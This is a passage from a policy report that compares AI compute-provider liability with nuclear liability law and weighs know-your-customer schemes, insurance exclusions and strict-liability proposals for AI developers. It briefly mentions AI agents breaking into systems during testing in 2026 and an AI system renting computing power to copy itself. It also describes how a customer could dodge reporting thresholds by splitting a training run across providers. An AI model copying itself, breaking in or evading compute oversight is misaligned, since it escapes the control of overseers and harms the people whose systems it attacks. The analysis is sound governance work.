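The operator of a failed plant had to compensate victims, whoever was at fault, up to 15 billion rupees (about $170 million at recent exchange rates). It could then try to recover that money from its supplier. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains that one route was a right of recourse in the supply contract. Whatever the contract said, Section 17(b) also allowed recourse when the accident resulted from an act of the supplier or its employee, including the supply of equipment "with patent or latent defects", as quoted in The South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*. A latent defect is one that a normal inspection would miss, so a supplier could face a claim long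 after the operator had accepted its equipment.

On paper, the operator could recover from a supplier only what it had paid out. A claim of $170 million would hurt a company like GE but not ruin it. Suppliers may have worried more about claims outside that limit. Section 46 of the law allowed other claims against operators, and a supplier might have feared that a court would let victims use it against suppliers too. Memories of the Bhopal gas leak were also vivid in India, which could have made a foreign company nervous about how it would be treated after a disaster.

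ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026), a news agency report, attributes the absence of private foreign suppliers in India to the 2010 law. Maria Korsnick, head of the American nuclear industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, told the news agency ANI that because liability "was not resolved", the two countries had made no significant progress in 20 years, according to The Tribune's *SHANTI Act has opened door for new day*.

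Liability was one of several obstacles. The Indian Express' *Govt pitch to US nuclear mission* describes a planned French project at Jaitapur, on India's west coast, that has been stalled for years. The French supplier, Areva, had raised concerns about liability, but the project's electricity would also have been expensive, and Areva had financial troubles. Meanwhile, Russia's state-owned Rosatom kept building reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. A state-backed supplier may worry less about lawsuits, or care more about winning influence.

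### What India changed in December 2025

According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), the new law, the SHANTI Act, channels liability to the operator alone and removes suppliers' statutory liability to the operator. An operator can still ask for a right of recourse in its contract, but a supplier can refuse to sign.

The law also doubled the operator's maximum liability to 30 billion rupees, which Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* converts to $340 million. That limit applies only to the largest reactors. The government covers the gap between the operator's limit and an overall limit of roughly $400 million, and India can also draw on the international fund. If an accident did $20 billion of damage, the Indian operator would pay less than 2% of it, compared with about 80% for the American industry.

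The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers* criticises the law for letting suppliers of defective equipment escape responsibility. The article also points out that civil courts can no longer hear disputes that the law assigns to the government or its claims bodies. The Bharatiya Janata Party fought to keep Section 17(b) in 2010, when it was in opposition, but was in power when Parliament dropped the provision during difficult trade talks with the United States.

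Suppliers soon showed interest, but they have been slow to commit. In May 2026 Korsnick led a delegation of about 20 American nuclear executives to India. She said companies would still look closely at "contract terms, recourse, insurance, and dispute resolution" (quoted in Singh, *US nuclear industry to closely follow SHANTI Act implementation in India*). The Indian government published draft rules for consultation in August (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). The American industry was then preparing detailed comments on them (The New Indian Express, *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India*, 2026).

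A news search found no signed contract for a foreign reactor since the law passed. That doesn't prove the law has failed, because companies take years to negotiate such contracts and may do so privately. Cost could also keep orders low. The Indian Express reports that Indian officials expect to rely mainly on a cheaper domestic design, and CSIS's *Back in Play* notes that renewable energy with storage usually costs less than new nuclear plants.

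In India, supplier liability probably discouraged some private companies, but removing it did not by itself bring them in. If liability was the main obstacle, orders should follow within a few years of the final rules.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say that the cap shifts part of the cost of the worst accidents from the nuclear industry to victims, or to taxpayers if Congress steps in. American homeowners cannot easily protect themselves, because their insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents. Supporters reply that the law guarantees compensation that victims might otherwise get late or not at all.

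The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. A rough formula for one reactor in one year is

Subsidy = chance of the accident × (damage − limit)

If an accident did $90 billion of damage, as Fukushima did, the American limit of $16.3 billion would leave $73.7 billion uncovered. (The limit would be $47.8 billion if three reactors failed at once, as they did at Fukushima.) If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 a year, the subsidy is worth about $740,000 a year per reactor, and if it is one in 10,000, about $7.4 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs all year and sells its power at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour takes in about $350 million a year, so the subsidy would be about 0.2% to 2% of revenue.

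The government also charged very little for the cover it provided in 1957. The fee was $30 a year for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce. The operator of a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat would have paid $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover. That price was fair only if the annual chance of an accident that used all the cover was no more than about one in 33,000, and nobody had enough experience of power reactors to know whether it was.

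These figures overstate what the cap is worth to a small company. Without a cap, a utility worth $10 billion that caused $90 billion of damage would go bankrupt, and the victims would still lose most of what it owed them. The cap is worth much more to a company that could pay, so a diversified supplier such as GE had more to gain from Price-Anderson than a small manufacturer with the same share of the blame.

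The second criticism is that a company takes less care when others will pay for its mistakes. In the $20 billion accident above, the owner at fault would pay only about 1% of the second layer. Contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites have broader protection, because the department can indemnify them for their whole liability. Congress repeatedly refused to make an exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

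By the mid-1980s those sites had serious safety and environmental problems. The department later paid about $78 million to settle a lawsuit over its uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio. Indemnity may have contributed, but the sites were also old and had spent decades making material for nuclear weapons, so the cause is hard to isolate. In 1988 Congress added fines and tougher criminal penalties for safety violations. Penalties can restore some of a contractor's incentive to be careful without exposing it to the full cost of an accident.

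### Mutual oversight after Three Mile Island

Defenders of the American system argue that insurance and inspection make up for much of the lost incentive. Private insurers have money at risk in the first layer, so they inspect plants and charge more for those that look dangerous. The second layer gives owners a reason to watch each other, because a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

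In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check each other's plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches how people work and grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives see how their plants compare with others. A poor grade can also raise a utility's property insurance premiums.

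Shared insurance payments are probably only part of the reason utilities cooperate. If regulators shut every reactor for six months after an accident, the owner of the 1,000-megawatt reactor above would lose about $175 million in revenue, slightly more than its largest possible payment in the second layer. Utilities also share a reputation, much as chemical companies did after Bhopal. INPO goes further than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did in its early years, because outside engineers inspect the plants.

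It is hard to tell how much safer INPO has made American reactors, because federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island and operators gained decades of experience. Keeping INPO's grades secret may encourage staff to speak frankly, but it prevents the public from checking whether INPO is tough enough. INPO is also mainly a system in which operators inspect each other. The closest equivalent in AI would be developers inspecting each other, with cloud providers in the position of GE and Westinghouse.

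### How well the comparison fits AI hosting

The comparison works best for legal liability. Like GE in the 1950s, Amazon and Microsoft own far more than the business that could cause the accident, which would give victims' lawyers a reason to sue them. In the earlier formula, the diversified provider that expected few customers to leave would accept up to a 57% chance of failure if the legal cost were $5 billion, but only up to about 4% if it were $500 billion.

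Open-ended liability could also shift dangerous work to companies with little to lose. Brown warns that without indemnity the Department of Energy might have to hire "judgment-proof" contractors, ones too poor to be worth suing. The same could happen in cloud computing. A specialised provider with $60 billion in assets could lose no more than that, so for the $5 billion gain in the earlier example it would serve a developer with up to about an 8% chance of failure. It would accept twice the risk that the diversified provider would, even if it were worse at checking its customers.

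In other ways AI hosting is quite different:

- **Types of accident.** The 1957 law covers harm from the radioactive or other hazardous properties of nuclear material, so courts and insurers can usually tell whether an accident qualifies. AI can cause harm through break-ins, bad advice, fraud or mistakes in other people's software, and a law would have to say which of these count.
- **Who the operator is.** A power reactor has a licensed operator on whom the law can place responsibility. An AI agent may involve a developer that trained it, a cloud company that sold it and a business that gave it access to its systems. Proposals to copy nuclear liability rules for AI would have to choose between them.
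- **What the supplier contributes.** A faulty valve can cause a reactor accident. A chip that works perfectly can run a dangerous model, so victims would usually have a weaker case against a company that only rents out chips than against a reactor maker.
- **Money already spent.** In 1956 GE and Westinghouse could wait for Congress before investing heavily in private power reactors. Cloud companies have already built data centres for AI developers and signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

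The last difference may matter most for whether suppliers hold back. Reactor makers could credibly threaten to stay out, and Congress wanted them enough to offer protection. If a court held a cloud provider liable for a developer's accident now, the provider would still have its data centres and the debt it took on to build them. It might demand an indemnity in future contracts, but its position would be much like that of the University of California in 1987, which signed because the alternative was to close its laboratories.

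## Proposals to make compute providers check and report on their customers

A government could require cloud providers to check their customers if it doubted that fear for their reputation would make them careful. US law already requires banks to identify their customers, look harder at risky ones and report suspicious activity. Researchers proposed similar know-your-customer checks for compute providers in 2023. The US government proposed a version for foreign customers in 2024 but had not finalised it by March 2025. California's governor vetoed a bill that would also have covered American customers.

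### A bank-style check for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that US providers check any customer who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. It measures computing power by the total number of arithmetic operations the customer's chips perform. A provider can estimate that number from its billing records, because it charges for each chip by the hour.

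They suggest setting the threshold at first to about the amount of computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have qualified at the time. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, lowering it if developers learned to do more with less computing power and perhaps raising it if society became better at coping with AI.

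For each customer above the threshold, the provider would record

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, address, directors and senior managers
- its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it
- what it wants the computing power for, and who any subtenants are
- any later use that does not fit the stated purpose
- whether the provider granted or refused the request.

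The provider would check these details against official registries but report only "high-risk" customers to the government. A customer might count as high-risk if it is on a US sanctions or export blacklist, has strong ties to a country of concern, has unexplained funding, or asks for far more computing power than today's leading models need. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably meet only the last criterion. Most of the others concern who the customer is, not how carefully it tests its models. Egan and Heim would also have providers ask customers to confirm that they follow safe development practices, but only if the government first made those practices compulsory.

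Regulators did not enforce the banking rules' reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers adapted by splitting large cash payments into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring.

### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues would also have compute providers help enforce AI law in general, beyond checking customers' identities. They propose four roles for providers, and the technology needed for some of these roles is much more ready than for others.

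| Job | What the provider does | What it needs | Feasible with 2024 technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Guards, access controls, firewalls | Yes against ordinary criminals, but not against well-funded state hackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps details of customers and their usage | Billing and account data it already holds | Yes |
| Verifier | Confirms identity, type of job and amount of computing | Account data, chip-hours, power use, network traffic | Likely, but not for training data or safety tests |
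| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules | Control of the hardware | Yes for a whole account, but not for a single model |

A provider's options after an accident depend on how the developer uses its service. Amazon can remove a Claude model from its own marketplace, as it had to during the Fable 5 suspension. But if a developer runs several models on rented chips, the provider cannot currently identify the dangerous one without looking at the customer's code or data. It can slow the account down, take away some of the chips or cut off everything.

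Neither proposal would have done much about the AI agent break-ins of 2026. OpenAI's suppliers already knew who OpenAI was, and the agents did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. Egan and Heim deal mainly with training and leave the running of finished models for later work. They want providers to confirm that every large customer is a genuine legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent computing power to copy itself. That check would not have helped at Modal, where the agents got in through a legitimate customer's account.

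### One large order, from sale to report

Suppose a start-up orders 50,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour, a bill of $288 million. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the start-up keeps them working at 40% of that speed on average. Over 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, the total is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10.4 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The reporting threshold in this example is 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Under a scheme that combined the two proposals, the order might go like this:

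1. **Before the sale.** Nobody buys 50,000 chips with a credit card. The sales team sees that the order could exceed the threshold, so the provider checks the start-up's owners, directors and funding before switching anything on.
2. **The declaration.** The start-up says it will use the chips to run a chatbot for the public, not to train a model.
3. **The first weeks.** The chips work at a steady rate and exchange a lot of data with each other, but very little with the internet. That looks like training. A public chatbot would be sending answers to its users.
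4. **The warnings.** Egan and Heim suggest alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which the start-up would reach on about day 29 and day 46. It would cross the threshold itself on about day 58.
5. **The questions.** The provider asks for an explanation. If the start-up can show that it is training several small models, it may have broken no rule except the one against false declarations. If it has no good answer, the provider reports it, and the government can order a pause with about half the run still to go.

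After these checks, a provider would know who owned a start-up customer and roughly how much computing it had used, but not whether the customer's model could help someone hack into a hospital's computers.

The estimate would be open to dispute. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total usage can be two to four times what goes into the final model, because the rest goes on experiments. On that basis, the start-up's model might have used as little as 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations, half the threshold. The result also depends on the assumed chip speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of full speed. At the chip speed assumed above, the same run would use about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Regulators would have to prescribe one method of counting, or customers near the threshold would dispute the reports.

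False alarms could be a bigger problem. Researchers have trained software to recognise types of AI job from hardware data. It was 95% accurate in one experiment, but under much tidier conditions than in a commercial data centre. Suppose a provider hosts 200 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and its software misses 5% of the undeclared runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs. It would catch nine or ten undeclared runs and also flag nine or ten innocent customers. A provider would hesitate to report a $288 million customer if half of its warnings were wrong, so it would need people to investigate each warning.

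The start-up could also split the run between three providers, each of which would handle about 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations. That would trigger the 50% alert at each provider but not reach the threshold. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting is impractical because a new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last, and so would need more than ten providers. This argument holds only for runs far above the threshold. To catch smaller ones, providers would have to share information about their customers, which might break antitrust law unless the government gave them permission.

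### What became law

Biden's order required the Commerce Department to write rules for part of such a scheme. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This would have been a big change for some providers. In comments on an earlier version, companies said that providers normally ask a new customer for an email address and a payment method, and that there was no standard beyond that.

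Providers would have had 15 days to report a training deal after learning of it. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024), "knowledge" included awareness that such training was highly probable, so providers could not have avoided the duty by ignoring obvious signs. They would also have had 30 days to drop a foreign reseller that they knew had failed to fix its problems, according to another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. But the rule covered only foreign customers, so it would not have required Amazon to check Anthropic or Microsoft to check OpenAI.

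*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks had a more secure basis because they came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

Biden's order also required companies to declare large computing clusters, and the bureau drafted a rule on this in September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The order set the cutoff for clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second. The start-up's 50,000 chips have only half that capacity, so a company would not have had to declare a cluster of that size, even though the cluster could train a model above the reporting threshold.

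California came closest to a duty that covered American customers. The main part of its bill SB 1047 concerned developers. It would have required them to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. A separate section applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. Whenever a customer rented enough power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to

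- establish the customer's identity and business purpose
- assess whether the customer meant to train such a model
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The shutdown duty went further than the federal proposal, since a provider would have had to be able to cut off its own largest customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, so the veto is little evidence of whether the duties on providers would have worked.

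SB 53, which California passed instead in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no equivalent of the cluster duties. The EU's AI Act also puts the reporting duty on developers, not on cloud companies that only rent out the chips. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the model's developer to notify the authorities.

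Export controls can still apply to cloud computing. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that exporters may need a licence if they know that a foreign cloud provider will use advanced chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and certain other countries. The warning covers a few forbidden uses and does not require general checks on AI developers.

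### How a common duty would change incentives

Neither proposal includes much discussion of whether providers would want to do the checking and reporting well. One advantage of giving all providers the same duty is that a provider could ask customers awkward questions without losing business to a rival that asked none.

Suppose the diversified provider in the earlier example starts questioning a developer about safety while its rivals do not, creating a 10% chance that the developer leaves. The developer's business is worth $20 billion to the provider, so asking carries an expected loss of up to $2 billion. If the questions make a failure one percentage point less likely, they are worth $2.15 billion to a provider that expects a failure to cost it 10% of its other business, but only $0.35 billion to one that expects to lose 1%, so the second provider would not ask. If every provider had to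 ask, the developer would gain nothing by leaving, and the questions would cost little more than staff time.

A legal duty could also protect a provider that refuses to serve a customer. Without one, a provider that cuts off a developer over safety concerns may have to defend the decision under its contract. A government order to stop service would be a much better defence. But the law would have to provide this protection explicitly, because a duty to report a customer does not by itself give the provider a right to suspend service.

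The drawback for providers is that victims' lawyers could use records of the checks against them. A lawyer could show, for example, that the provider received a warning on day 29 and kept the chips running until the end. Suppose that checking halves the chance of a failure from 2% to 1%, but raises the provider's legal costs after a failure from $5 billion to $50 billion. Other losses are $30 billion, as in the earlier example where few customers leave.

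| | Chance of failure | Legal cost | Total loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 2% | 5 | 35 | 0.70 |
| Checks, with the records used against the provider | 1% | 50 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Checks, with legal protection | 1% | 5 | 35 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the public is safer but the provider is slightly worse off, so it would lobby against the duty or do the checks as superficially as the law allowed. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting providers that follow the rules from some liability claims. If the protection were too generous, though, providers would fill in the forms without investigating any further.

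Penalties for missed reports could cause the opposite problem. A provider that can be fined for failing to report a customer, but not for a false alarm, will report almost every customer. It could then tell the public that it had warned the government, which would protect its reputation whether or not anyone read the report.

Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks on AI developers in 2023, well before any law required them. This is consistent with a diversified provider worrying about its customers' behaviour and wanting its rivals to share the cost of policing it. But large companies also cope with new rules more easily than small ones, and Microsoft may have preferred a modest duty to a stricter one. The consultancy Ankura thought the federal rule would set a "baseline regulatory playing field" for the industry, which would suit a provider that already did most of what the rule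 required.

### Customers' secrets

Companies rent from a cloud provider on the understanding that it will not look at their data. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by ITIF, a think tank that supports technological innovation, argues that collecting and sharing more customer information would put customers' privacy at risk and make US providers less competitive, without stopping malicious users.

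Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only chip-hours, hardware type and similar details that the provider already has, not access to code or data. This is a good answer for the few dozen companies that might train a frontier model, whose ownership is mostly known. It works less well for the federal rule, which covered foreign customers of every size.

Foreign customers also worry about what the US government might do with the information. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the government used surveillance powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that a provider could report a European customer to that customer's own government, which would share some information with the US government. If Europe had no such scheme, a customer could rent from a European provider, although it might struggle to find 50,000 advanced chips there. The US could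 use its control over chip exports to press other countries to adopt similar rules, but Heim and colleagues warn that this could damage American chip makers.

### Developers that own their data centres

Google and xAI train models in their own data centres, so a know-your-customer check would require each company to report on itself. Anthropic plans to lease more data centres directly, which would leave its cloud suppliers with less to observe.

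Egan and Heim would consider extending the record-keeping duty to in-house computing. Heim and colleagues say that companies should not escape such a duty by calling their usage "internal", and that these companies may need outside supervision, such as direct government inspections and whistleblower protections. When the computing is in-house, the provider is no longer an intermediary, and the government might as well regulate the developer directly.

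### Providers that own shares in the customer

Microsoft, Amazon and Google own shares in developers they would have to check and report on. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer linked in this way have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" because both profit when the developer makes rapid progress.

A report that Anthropic had broken a safety rule might lower its share price by 5%. A fall of that size from the first-day price would cost Amazon about $7.6 billion if it held its maximum 12% stake. SB 1047 capped a cluster operator's penalty for a set of related violations at $10 million. If money were the only consideration, Amazon would therefore do better not to report honestly, at any plausible risk of being caught.

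Amazon, a shareholder in Anthropic, reportedly warned officials about Anthropic's models in June 2026, which suggests that money is not the only consideration. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so a provider that owns shares in a developer may have a reason to report too much as well as too little. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes the big cloud companies as suppliers to, customers of, competitors of and investors in the same firms. It says the Federal Trade Commission found that they gave companies they had invested in priority over smaller start-ups for scarce chips.

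Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny for providers with such ties, along with spot checks and rules to keep them independent of their customers. They would also use antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. The Vanderbilt group goes further and wants structural separation, which would probably force a company to choose between running a cloud and owning businesses that depend on it. When a developer uses several providers, a simpler safeguard would be for the regulator to add up the usage in their records and compare the total with what the developer declares. A provider that hid part of a customer's usage would then risk exposure, unless the developer had also left that part out.

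### A concentrated market

New duties could make it harder for small providers to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which the Vanderbilt group says hold about two-thirds of a $600 billion market. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect far lower costs for cloud providers, because so few customers would exceed the threshold. A $2 million investigation of the start-up above would add less than 1% to the start-up's bill. A specialised provider could afford that but might lack staff who knew how to do the work.

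Concentration also makes the scheme easier to run. Regulators would have only a few providers to supervise, and a developer rejected by one would have few others to try. But each provider would have great power over who could build advanced AI. The Vanderbilt group therefore combines know-your-customer checks with neutrality rules. If the rules required a cloud company to treat all its customers alike, it would need a legal reason to turn a developer away, such as a failed check, and could no longer do so just to protect its reputation.

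### Whether computing power is the right trigger

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding by spending more time on each question. The model almost certainly fell below the bill's computing threshold. Developers could also dispute whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

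They would rather regulate any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. This would suit a provider in one respect, because it knows what it has charged a customer and would not have to guess what the chips were doing. However, Anthropic buys computing from at least five suppliers, and none of them sees its whole budget. The regulator could get the total more easily from Anthropic's accounts, and the providers would then only have to confirm their part.

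## Liability, insurance and audits for AI developers

A government could try to make AI safer by changing the rules for developers instead of cloud providers. It could make developers pay for accidents, carry insurance or submit to audits, and each of these would also affect their suppliers. In the earlier rule for deciding whether to serve a developer, liability law and insurance mostly change L, the provider's legal cost, though they can also affect D, the cost of unpaid contracts and empty data centres. An audit helps the provider estimate p, the chance of a failure. Lowering L or D makes the provider more willing to serve a developer, but also gives it less reason to find out how careful that developer is.

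### Whether victims could sue a compute provider today

An American harmed by an AI model could sue the compute provider for negligence. The victim would have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and thereby caused the harm. A company that only rents out chips has a good argument that it owed no such duty, because US courts do not usually expect one business to control another. One exception is negligent entrustment, which means giving something to a person you know is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. A provider that kept the chips running after learning that a developer's agents were attacking hospitals would be in a much weaker position than one that knew nothing.

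Product liability law can make a seller pay for a defective product even if the seller was careful. A chip that works properly is not defective, whatever model it runs. A cloud company that resells the model is more exposed, because in many states everyone in the chain of sale can be liable. But courts have not settled whether a model is a product or a service.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia sue Google as well as Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. She alleged, among other things, that Google had supplied the computing power. But Google had done much more than rent chips to the start-up. It had also licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

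The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, victims can claim against the importer, which might be a cloud company that sells an American model to Europeans. A hosting service could count as a component, but its provider would be liable only if the hosting itself was defective. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a bank whose records an AI agent destroyed would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but dropped it in 2025.

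L is therefore probably low for a provider that only rents out chips, and hard to estimate for one that resells models.

### Weil's case for strict and punitive liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants developers to pay for the harm their models cause, whether or not anyone can prove negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already makes people pay for harm caused by such "abnormally dangerous" activities, however careful they were.

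Ordinary damages would still miss the worst risks, because nobody could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes extra, punitive damages in smaller cases that a court can still deal with. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident of a similar kind. If the smaller accident happens, the court adds

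$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

to the ordinary damages. Before releasing the model, the developer then faces an expected bill that includes the catastrophe.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises several objections. Using punitive damages in this way would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Small accidents that resemble the catastrophe may be hard to find, and courts would have to guess at the probabilities. In the example, a jury that put the probability of the catastrophe at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million would award $10 billion. Trout suspects that some developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

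Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his proposals are much more controversial than his account of existing law. He disagrees with scholars who see lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation is in place. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, the risks that developers create for other people.

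The plan has mixed effects for suppliers. Victims who can easily win against a rich developer have less need to sue its cloud company, which lowers L. Careful developers also lower p. But strict liability for developers doesn't by itself protect anyone else from being sued, and a large enough award would leave suppliers with unpaid bills (D). At its revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would take about 11 days to earn $1 billion and about three years to earn $100 billion, so a $100 billion award could bankrupt it. Weil would also require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). That would protect suppliers as well as victims, if insurers sold enough coverage.

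### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers have been moving the other way. Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers copy, issued three optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each removes when generative AI causes the harm:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
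- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work.

Verisk's general liability exclusions define generative AI broadly, to include any machine-learning model that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professional advisers and pension trustees. The exclusion applies to almost any use or development of AI, and even to a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

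It is unclear how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Insurance News reported in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" them. But in July 2026, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were using them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead. Jones Day (2026) points out that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses, such as those a business suffers when an AI system failure forces it to stop work.

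Insurers added the exclusions in response to lawsuits. The insurance broker Gallagher counted a 978% increase in AI-related cases from 2021 to 2025. Most of these cases concerned copyright, privacy, discrimination and similar complaints, so the exclusions are weak evidence that insurers expect an AI catastrophe.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable, which include whether losses are random, whether the insurer can estimate them, and how large they could get. Frontier AI is harder to insure because one faulty model can harm thousands of policyholders at once, which could make total losses very large, and because the developer knows far more about the model than the insurer does.

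Microsoft or Amazon could pay most claims without insurance. A specialised provider has less money, and an exclusion for harm "arising out of" generative AI might apply to nearly everything its data centres do. The provider's L would then rise even if the law stayed the same. Resellers could also face more claims, because a hospital whose own insurer refuses to pay will look for another company that can pay.

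### Trout's plan for compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a scheme modelled on American nuclear liability law. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, or easily could have, its developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a fixed limit. The developer would have to insure against this liability.

Trout sees three main benefits in the insurance. It provides money that a bankrupt developer would not have. It also turns a vague future cost into a bill the developer must pay now, which matters because the companies that most underestimate the danger may be the ones that get ahead. Finally, insurers with their own money at risk would inspect developers, model how accidents happen, and lobby for stricter rules.

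A limit on liability could protect careless developers, but Trout argues that a company can never pay more than it has, so a limit set well above its means, combined with compulsory insurance, makes it bear more of the cost. He doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. But Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.27 trillion after their first day of trading, so a $200 billion limit might now protect Anthropic more than it protects victims, although a catastrophe would destroy much of that value. Insurers might also struggle to offer $200 billion of cover, which is 400 times the private insurance on an American nuclear site.

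For larger risks, Trout's paper on uninsurable risks proposes a government scheme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous experts thought it was. The experts would include the developers themselves, who have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would pay the experts using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. If the experts predict that 20% of the panel will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus because their answer was more common than predicted. In theory, experts then earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too. Trout would also add independent experts, fine collusion, and perhaps ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

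The fees would help pay for safety research, and projects that several developers support would get more public money. Under the matching formula Trout favours, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get a $12 million top-up, while a project that received $4 million from one developer would get no top-up.

A provider would gain a lot from the first scheme, because its L for a catastrophe falls almost to zero if only the developer can be liable. The second scheme might give it an outside estimate of p, which it can't easily get elsewhere. If the government published each developer's fee, a provider could see which developers the experts considered most dangerous.

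Other researchers doubt that the nuclear model transfers so easily to AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind needs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes that private insurers pay for a catastrophe first, then the industry, then the government. It also points out that a government promising help in advance can demand security measures in return.

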